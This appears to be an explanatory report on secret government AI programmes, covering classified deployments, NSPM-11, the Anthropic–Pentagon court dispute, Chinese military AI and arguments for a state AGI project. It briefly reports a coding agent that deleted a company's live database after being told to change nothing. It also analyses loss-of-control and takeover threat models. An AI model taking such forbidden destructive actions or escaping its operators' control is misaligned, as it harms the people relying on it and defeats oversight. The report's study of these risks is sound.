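# Secret government AI programmes and the risk of losing control of them

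## What is a secret government AI programme, and what would it mean to lose control of one?

A secret government AI programme is state work on artificial intelligence whose details, and sometimes existence, are kept from the public by law. Governments already run commercial AI models on classified networks (which are cut off from the public internet and open only to cleared staff). Some officials and writers want a state project, closed to outsiders, to build far more capable systems before a rival country does. The worry is that such a project might produce a system its operators could not correct or switch off. Many films have shown this outcome, and the usual reference is Skynet, the military network in the Terminator series. Claims about the subject variously rest on published laws and contracts, unnamed officials, proposals or fiction, and people often mix these up.

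### How far the state is involved

In the least secret arrangement, an agency buys a copy of a model that a company trained for the general market and runs it on a classified network, as in the agreements of 2026. The agency's use of the model is secret, including the documents staff load, the questions they ask and what the agency does with the answers. The model itself is familiar, and outside researchers can test the public version.

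A trained model is a very large file of numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. If an agency takes a commercial model and continues training it on secret data, such as intercepted messages or weapons designs, traces of that data end up in the weights, so the file presumably has to stay secret too. Outsiders then can't examine the agency's version, even if the original commercial model is widely used.

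A government can also put pressure on private laboratories without owning them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order encouraging developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to a model for 30 days before its release; earlier drafts had 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order only encourages cooperation, but the government might be able to compel companies under the Defense Production Act, which Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) discusses in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and direct the distribution of materials and services needed to fulfil them. A government that used it to claim most of the country's AI computing power could stop large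 private training runs without nationalising any company. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that people dispute whether it could do so without Congress or the courts.

The most extreme version is a single project under direct state control, built to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" with that goal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a US National Project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to take control of AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the capacity for a worldwide halt to AI development, and they describe the project largely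 to warn against it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralising is wise. Both works treat the project as something a government might do.

### How much is secret

Programmes also vary in how secret they are, independently of the first scale. An agency may admit that a programme exists, and even what it costs, while hiding what it has produced. It may also hide the spending. The United States publishes its yearly totals for intelligence spending but keeps nearly all of the breakdown secret. An agency may also conceal a programme's existence from the public. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, began work in 1961, and the government did not acknowledge it until 1992.

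So a heavily state-run programme can be quite open. Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, is public. It required the Department of Energy to identify the federal supercomputers and catalogue the datasets that could be used for the work, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. Conversely, an agency could buy an ordinary commercial model through a secret contract.

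Most of the law behind this secrecy is older than AI. In ordinary classification, an official decides that releasing a piece of government information would damage national security and marks it with a classification level. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set out the American levels as Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, with Top Secret reserved for information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage". To read classified information, a person must have a clearance at the right level and need the information for their job. Giving each worker only the part of a secret that their job requires is called compartmentalisation.

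Special access programmes restrict access further. Each admits only the people on its own list, and a Top Secret clearance alone is not enough to join them. Some programmes are "unacknowledged", meaning that their existence is itself secret. US law still requires the Pentagon to report its special access programmes, including these, to the defence committees of Congress. For the most sensitive, called "waived" programmes, the Secretary of Defense can limit reporting to the chairs and senior minority members of those committees. The outside check is then a handful of people, most of whom presumably have no training in machine learning.

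Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons automatically counts as "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and as written, the rule covers even a bomb design that a private citizen works out independently. The government tried to enforce it in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, pieced together by a journalist without a security clearance. A judge blocked publication, other outlets printed similar material, and the government dropped the case before any higher court had settled whether the doctrine is constitutional.

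The Acts cover only nuclear matters. A private laboratory that discovers a training method owns it and can normally publish it, unless a contract, an export rule or a secrecy order on a patent application prevents this. That accounts for much of the difference between today's AI industry and a Manhattan Project for AI. The physicists of the 1940s worked in secret from the start, whereas a state AGI project would have to impose secrecy on a field whose methods thousands of people already know.

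### AGI, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Definitions of AGI vary. Hastings-Woodhouse defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas, which is stricter than "nearly all". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work. Barnett and Scher's definition emphasises power, describing systems that substantially surpass humanity in every *strategically relevant* activity. This is perhaps more useful for discussing states, since a system could win a war without being good at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

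An agent is an AI system that uses tools (such as a web browser, a command line or an email account) to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its makers intend. It is unknown how hard very capable systems are to align. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as placing the difficulty anywhere from "very easy to impossible". Alignment in this sense does not guarantee decent behaviour, since a system perfectly aligned with a brutal government would itself be brutal.

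The word "superintelligence" has needed special care since the autumn of 2026. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The Hindustan Times printed the order in full in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The phrase was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026) had pointed out a few days earlier in *'Super Intelligence'*, but section 3 of the order gives it the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which would seem to include a program that recommends films.

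The order has had little practical effect so far. It changes no statute and places no duty on private parties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. For now, an official reference to "Super Intelligence" on a classified network may refer to a chatbot that summarises cables.

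The same goes for the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its announced work is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others and to deliver a report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Eastern Eye, though its name and its intelligence chief make it sound much like a secret project in a film. The name has also made the technical term "superintelligence" ambiguous. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote later that autumn that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams had to explain in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that he meant the technical sense and not the president's.

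### Losing control, and two things that resemble it

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had misclassified the aircraft as an incoming missile. This was a terrible accident involving a weapon with autonomous functions, but the operators, who believed the classification, could have held fire or shut the battery down at any time.

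Misuse by the people in charge is different from loss of control. Suppose a security service uses a capable model to find and silence the government's opponents. The system is doing what its operators want, so better alignment would, if anything, make the problem worse. Barnett and Scher treat loss of control, misuse, war and the entrenchment of an authoritarian regime as separate risks. The distinction matters because a policy can reduce one risk while increasing another. They rate the US National Project as low risk for misuse, because few people would have access, but high risk for the other three. These ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

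In the strict sense, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that US defence documents also use the phrase for an adversary seizing a weapon, stolen information and mishaps in air combat. In aviation it can mean that a plane has left its intended flight path.

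AI specialists define loss of control differently, and disagree mainly on whether control has to be gone for good. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act covers "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by an international panel, adds the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a real case in which a coding agent wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the European definition, since the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it does not count under the report's definition, because people easily regained control. Much of the argument over whether loss of control has already happened, including in the incidents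 of 2026, depends on which definition is used.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem starts earlier, with the failure to define control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires that people can choose and revise their goals, that they have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, that they have enough capacity to handle obstacles, and that the parts of their system work towards roughly the same ends. An off switch only provides a way to intervene. If a programme's staff misread what their system is doing, they have lost control of it even if the switch still works.

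Chin and colleagues also hold that control is relative to who has it and at what level, which seems especially apt for secret work. A programme's engineers might control their system while the ministers who answer for it have no idea what it does. But this broad definition also includes misuse, since a public whose government turns an obedient AI against it has lost control in this sense too. The narrower meaning is easier to work with when asking whether a system might escape its operators.

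Loss of control also comes in grades. Stix and colleagues sort cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and arrive at three:

- **Deviation** does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. The wiped database belongs here. The everyday equivalent is a car that skids on ice for two seconds before the driver gets it back.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage, and people can stop it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A controlled burn that gets away is a fair comparison. In April 2022 the US Forest Service lost hold of one in New Mexico, and the resulting fire burned more than 340,000 acres before crews contained it in August.
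- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human extinction. Everyday life offers no example of that severity, but it does of the permanence: in 1935 scientists working for Queensland's sugar industry released cane toads to eat beetles, and Australia has had cane toads ever since.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national threats. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the damage in dollars. They scored each of the 12 from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × log(dollars) / log(550 trillion). The $1.4 billion line scores 62, and the least damaging scenario, at $30 billion, scores about 71. Four of the 12 end in extinction. All 12 are disasters far more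 damaging than the deleted database, which is the sort of incident that has actually happened.

The method has a weakness, which Stix and colleagues partly acknowledge. They had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes. As a result, every scenario falls on the diagonal, and the scheme in effect has only one dimension. A permanent but moderate harm, like the toads, has no obvious place in it. A secret programme could cause such a harm if a copy of its system got onto the internet and did modest damage for decades because nobody could find and delete it.

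## What secret AI work are governments known to be doing?

Official documents show that governments run commercial AI models on classified networks and plan to do much more of it. Press reports citing unnamed officials also describe models trained on secret intelligence. There is no public evidence that any government is running a secret project to build AGI, although people often claim that one must exist.

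### What official documents establish

In May 2026 the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Three of them, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, train their own frontier models. Reflection is a young company that builds models whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia is best known for its chips, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mostly rent out computing power.

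The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret. The Pentagon's public cloud computing rules do not define Level 7, but contractors generally use the name for systems that hold more sensitive material.

The announcement gives no prices, does not name the models and describes the permitted use only as "lawful operational use". It does include figures for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, which 1.3 million people had used in five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. But the portal serves an unclassified network, according to a February 2026 Reuters report in iTnews, *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*, so these figures are little help in judging classified use. Outsiders sometimes have to sue for more information,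 as The Intercept, a news site, did to obtain the records used in Biddle (2026), *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is the fullest statement of American policy. Trump signed it on 5 June to replace a Biden-era memorandum. It tells agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in new models from several suppliers. Officials also had 90 days to plan high-security computing centres and a range for testing AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum,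 Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismisses the passages on constitutional rights as lip service.

The memorandum also requires that systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. These are close to what AI safety researchers mean by control and alignment. An agency that met both standards would face little risk of losing control of its systems, but nobody knows how to guarantee either one for a very capable system. The memorandum tells agencies to prioritise research on the problem, and it gave them 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, some of which may stay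 classified.

Another rule requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company's promise not to interfere would therefore not be enough. If the maker kept a remote off switch, that would seem to break the rule even if nobody ever used it. The rule does not limit the government's own power to switch a system off.

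The memorandum also lets agencies develop AI internally where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. It called for a classified annex within 90 days, that is, by early September. The annex could be a list of sensitive systems or the charter of a large programme, but nothing public suggests that it is a charter.

The Genesis Mission is the Department of Energy's programme for AI in science. Trump's order of November 2025 describes models for scientific research and agents to help run experiments. It also compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which makes the mission easier to mistake for a secret AGI project. NSPM-11 tells the department to use the mission to work on AI for national security as well. The department already had some experience of this, since it oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. In 2025 one of these laboratories,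 Los Alamos, put an OpenAI model on a supercomputer called Venado, which it moved to a classified network. The Genesis Mission therefore probably has a classified branch by now, but its stated aim is still to build research tools.

### What unnamed officials have told reporters

In March 2026 a US defence official told MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the plan, under which a copy of a company's model would learn from material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely, and only with a clearance. Officials wanted to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

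Until then, models on classified networks could read secret documents but did not learn from them. Reading a document does not change a model's weights, but training does, so a later user might extract information they are not cleared to know. This conflicts with compartmentalisation. An agency can restrict who opens each file, but it has no reliable way to make a model trained on many files show each user only what they are cleared to see. The agency would probably have to keep a separate model for each compartment, or accept that everyone with access to the model has some access to everything it was trained on.

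This was one official's account of a plan, so it does not show that the training took place. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models that September. These models may be the result of the plan, but tuning could equally mean extra training on unclassified manuals, or making a model less likely to refuse a soldier's questions about explosives.

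The New York Times also reported in May 2026 on a request for $9 billion to buy chips for the spy agencies, which were short of them, and on a classified contract between Anthropic and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The contract is surprising because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then removing Anthropic's products from its systems as a security risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) offers some support for the contract's existence, since it notes news reports that the NSA had begun to deploy Mythos, a new Anthropic model, that spring. This is weaker corroboration than a court document might suggest, because the judge was also citing the press.

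### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same order is among the best public sources on how the military uses a commercial model, because both sides had to put evidence before a judge. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

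In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the consequences a mistake might have. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

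The Pentagon argued that the military answers to the law and to elected leaders, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objected to letting a private company set the rules for the American military. He told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the red lines. He worried that this could be disastrous in an emergency. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

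Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could buy from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it move off Claude. The court dispute was about what the government did next. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

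Anthropic challenged them in two courts, which ruled in opposite ways. In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and again in her full ruling of 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would do so. She also pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal.

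The federal appeals court in Washington had refused on 8 April to suspend the ban while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The case concerned a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the motive. He also found that the contract dispute, not the company's public statements, had led to the ban. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", should mean something deceptive, and warned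 that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked.

Because the rulings concern different laws, the ban under the 2018 act survives Lin's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely.

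For this report, the evidence about who can switch off a military model is more useful than the outcome of the case. Michael had justified the ban partly by warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government later backed away from this claim. Unrebutted evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after handing it over, and cannot see what users type. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene. The two red lines were therefore contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

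Training is different, because a model that has learned to refuse a task will tend to refuse it on any network. Yet the appeals court accepted such training as grounds for exclusion. That ruling and the rule in NSPM-11 leave the government as the only party that can limit, change or stop a model in the field. One advantage is that a spy who broke into the company could not turn off an army's software. The disadvantage is that the people who know the model best cannot notice or stop bad behaviour once the model is in use. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each model before they approve it, but after that only the Pentagon's own staff can catch and correct problems.

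### China and other states

Public purchasing notices show some of China's military AI work. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in the army's records for part of 2020. In 2025 the centre published a study of nearly 2,900 AI-related contract awards from the previous two years. The purchases include drones, tools for analysing surveillance and software to support commanders' decisions. The army's secret purchases do not appear in these records.

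Like the Pentagon, the Chinese military adapts models made by others. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. The researchers had described it in a published paper, so the work was not secret. In 2025 Reuters found army tenders that named DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models are also free to download. Because tenders are only requests for bids, they don't show whether soldiers ended up using DeepSeek's models.

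It is harder to tell whether China's government is pursuing AGI, partly because the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either artificial general intelligence or merely general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. When the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to it in April 2023, it could have meant either. But the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence works openly towards AGI. In 2023 its director, Zhu Songchun, urged the government to treat AGI as it had once treated the "two bombs, one satellite" programme, which gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as his company's goal, and in 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, spoke of superintelligence.

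National policy has put more weight on spreading AI through the economy. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for new AI devices and agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chinese companies and at least one state-backed institute openly pursue AGI, but there is no public record of a central crash programme like the one Zhu proposed. That absence is less reassuring than it would be in the United States, because China has no equivalent of the Anthropic case, in which a court made the military explain itself.

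In March 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had been training its own language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. They relied on former officials, most of them unnamed, and on a public talk by a man who had worked on the project. The model was meant to understand spoken Arabic and answer questions about the people under surveillance. This raises serious privacy concerns, but nothing in the reports suggests that the model was near the frontier. France has openly built Asgard, a supercomputer near Paris for classified military AI.

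### Do governments have AI years ahead of the public's?

For frontier models, the American evidence mostly contradicts the popular claim that the military is ten or twenty years ahead of the public. NSPM-11 orders agencies to close "the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what national security staff have, an order the government probably wouldn't need if it already had far better models. In February 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company whose models the military could use in classified settings, according to the Reuters account in iTnews. OpenAI agreed that same month to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, but the Pentagon did not announce its arrival until 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

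The Anthropic dispute is stronger evidence against a better secret system, because the Pentagon had every reason to use one if it had it. Instead, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" while threatening the company. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed at the start of September, and Vincent reported that classified work had still not fully moved on September 11. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. Someone who believes a better system exists could reply that the Pentagon kept it hidden despite these difficulties, or that it serves some other purpose. Both are possible, but they make the claim very hard to test.

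The chip request is decent evidence against a large hidden lead today, but much weaker evidence about what the agencies could do in a few years. Agencies with a vast hidden computing centre would hardly need to ask for $9 billion because they were short of chips, and each of the largest American technology companies spends several times that on data centres in a year. However, if one top-end AI chip costs roughly $40,000 and all the money went on chips, it would buy about 225,000 of them, enough for a serious attempt at training a large model. The agencies could just as well need the chips to run existing models for many thousands of analysts.

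Governments have kept technical leads secret before. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, found a way for two people to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Three academics in the United States published essentially the same method in 1977, and GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997. IBM and the NSA knew of a powerful code-breaking technique, differential cryptanalysis, by 1974, some 16 years before academics published it. The US Air Force first flew its F-117 stealth aircraft in 1981 and acknowledged it in 1988.

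None of these looks much like a frontier model. The codes needed a few mathematicians and very little equipment, and stealth bombers had no civilian market, so the state had little competition. AI companies compete with governments for researchers and chips, can pay far more than a government salary, and earn money by selling what they build. A secret lead is more plausible in a narrow field where agencies have unusual data and a strong motive, such as breaking codes, finding flaws in software or making sense of intercepted calls. A clever training method could also stay secret for a while, as Cocks's idea did, although its inventors would need a lot of computing power to test whether it worked at scale.

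Officials may also see a company's new model before the public does. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and Trump's June order encourages this kind of early access. This probably puts a few officials weeks or months ahead of everyone else.

### How much the lack of evidence proves

A lack of evidence counts against a secret project only to the extent that the project would have left evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 10% chance of a huge secret AGI project, and that such a project would have had an 80% chance of leaving some public trace by now. If no trace has appeared, their estimate should fall to 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. If they start with the same 10% estimate for a small team that had only a 10% chance of leaving a trace, it should fall only to 0.1 × 0.9 /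 (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9), or about 9%.

At least with today's methods, a project to outdo the leading companies would need enormous amounts of electricity, a great many chips and hundreds of specialists, whose former colleagues would wonder where they had gone. Official silence on its own is poor evidence that no such project exists, as the National Reconnaissance Office shows. But even that agency's name had leaked into print by 1973, about 12 years after it began work. A secret AGI project that began last year might not have had time to leak.

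A secret project inside an existing company is the hardest kind to rule out. A frontier laboratory already has the chips, power supply and staff, and it routinely holds unreleased models. If a government signed a secret contract for one of those models, or for a more capable version, there might be no new building or unexplained power line to find.

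## What is the case for a classified state project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state AGI project in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series on where AI was heading. He mainly forecasts that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone likes the idea, but he also argues that it would be the least bad option.

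Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and then to deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thinks it was a mistake to keep the Manhattan Project secret from Congress, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials. So the public would presumably know that the project existed, but not what it was building.

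*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how a classified state AI project might work and how it might fail. The two brothers run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They blacked out parts of the published text, so readers can't check some of their evidence.

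### A rival could gain a decisive lead

The first argument has two premises. One is that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, speeding up progress so much that a lead of a few months would become a huge gap in ability. The other is that a state could turn that gap into military power. Aschenbrenner expects the entire American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s, and worries about superhuman hacking and stealthy drone swarms that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before the country could use them. The leading state would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others. Harris and Harris think this advantage might be permanent. If they are right, even a modest chance that China gets there first would justify an expensive effort to prevent it.

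The second premise is the easier one to doubt. Even a brilliant weapon design is useless until someone builds and tests the weapon, which takes factories and time. Meanwhile, the other side would still have nuclear missiles on submarines that are very hard to find. Even as the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, the United States could not stop the Soviet Union from taking over Eastern Europe. Aschenbrenner could reply that a superintelligence might find the submarines and run the factories, and nobody can rule that out.

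Even if both premises are true, they only show that the United States should stay ahead. American companies already make many of the most capable models, so advocates need a further reason to involve the state so heavily, and they usually cite the risk of theft.

### Companies can't keep out foreign spies

A spy who copied a model's weights could take in an afternoon what a company had spent many billions of dollars building. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't protect itself once China's intelligence services make stealing the weights their top priority. The company would need the government to vet and monitor its staff, guard its data centres and provide the sealed, guarded rooms where officials handle secrets. He thinks this argument almost justifies the project on its own. Theft would also undo a careful company's work on safety, since the thief could run the stolen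 system with no precautions.

Harris and Harris argue that America has no lead over China until its laboratories are secure. In one of their scenarios, an American company gets close to superintelligence. China notices, copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the company's remaining work, and finishes the system itself.

The evidence for theft on this scale is mixed. Harris and Harris write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. They cite public cases: Chinese hackers sent OpenAI employees deceptive emails to get into their accounts, others obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' cloud data, and a former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. None of these cases involved the weights of a frontier model. The claim that foreign states regularly steal such weights comes from unnamed laboratory employees. It is plausible, but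 outsiders cannot confirm it.

There is better evidence that protecting the weights would be difficult. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) summarises a five-level scale for the security of AI models, devised by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. Level 1 stops amateur hackers, while Level 5 is meant to stop the world's best spy agencies, which can put more than 1,000 people on a job. Such an agency might bribe a technician, tamper with hardware before delivery, and work out a model's design from the electricity its computers use, all at the same time and for years.

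Governments have more experience than companies at keeping secrets, but they also lose them. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge collection of files from the NSA in 2013. Two years later the US government admitted that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had taken the records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Many of those records were background checks for security clearances.

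The need for security also doesn't show that the state has to build the system. Arnold's *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) accepts most of Harris and Harris's findings but doubts that a full Manhattan-style programme is necessary. Arnold is a political scientist who has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does. He would leave low-risk models alone and require companies with intermediate-risk models to publish safety evaluations. Companies with the most dangerous models would have to use staff with security clearances and government-audited data centres, and the law would treat the models as state secrets. This seems a strong reply, because the companies would get most of the protection that Aschenbrenner wants without merging.

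Security cannot fully protect a model that outsiders can use. A rival can ask it many questions and train a smaller model to imitate the answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek did this to one of its models. This risk favours a classified project, whose model might never be open to the public, but withholding the model would also keep the public from benefiting from it.

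### Someone accountable should be in command

Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, a company head shouldn't control it alone. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. In democracies, he argues, courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained armies for centuries, while the arrangements AI companies invented to restrain themselves failed their first test. He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within five days. The Pentagon made a smaller version of this argument in its dispute with Anthropic, when it objected to a supplier setting limits on what the military could do.

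I think the trouble with this argument is in one of Aschenbrenner's own footnotes.

He writes that a chief executive could overthrow the government without any help from employees, because AI would already be doing most of their work. A president whose army consisted largely of AI systems would not need soldiers' help either. A system that does whatever its commander wants would carry out an illegal order that an officer could refuse. Secrecy would also make courts and newspapers weaker restraints, because they can't easily challenge a programme they know little about.

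Harris and Harris recognise the problem and want mechanisms similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. The comparison is awkward because the American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. A project that copied this arrangement would move the power from a chief executive to a president. Voters can remove a president, which is an advantage, but only if the president can't use the system to stay in office.

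### A merged project could afford to slow down

Competing companies find it hard to stop when something looks wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose the best American company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and ten months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it pauses for three months to investigate a worrying test, the competitor overtakes it. If the two American companies merged, they could pause for the same three months and still be seven months ahead of China. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead. Pooling chips and researchers might also lengthen the lead.

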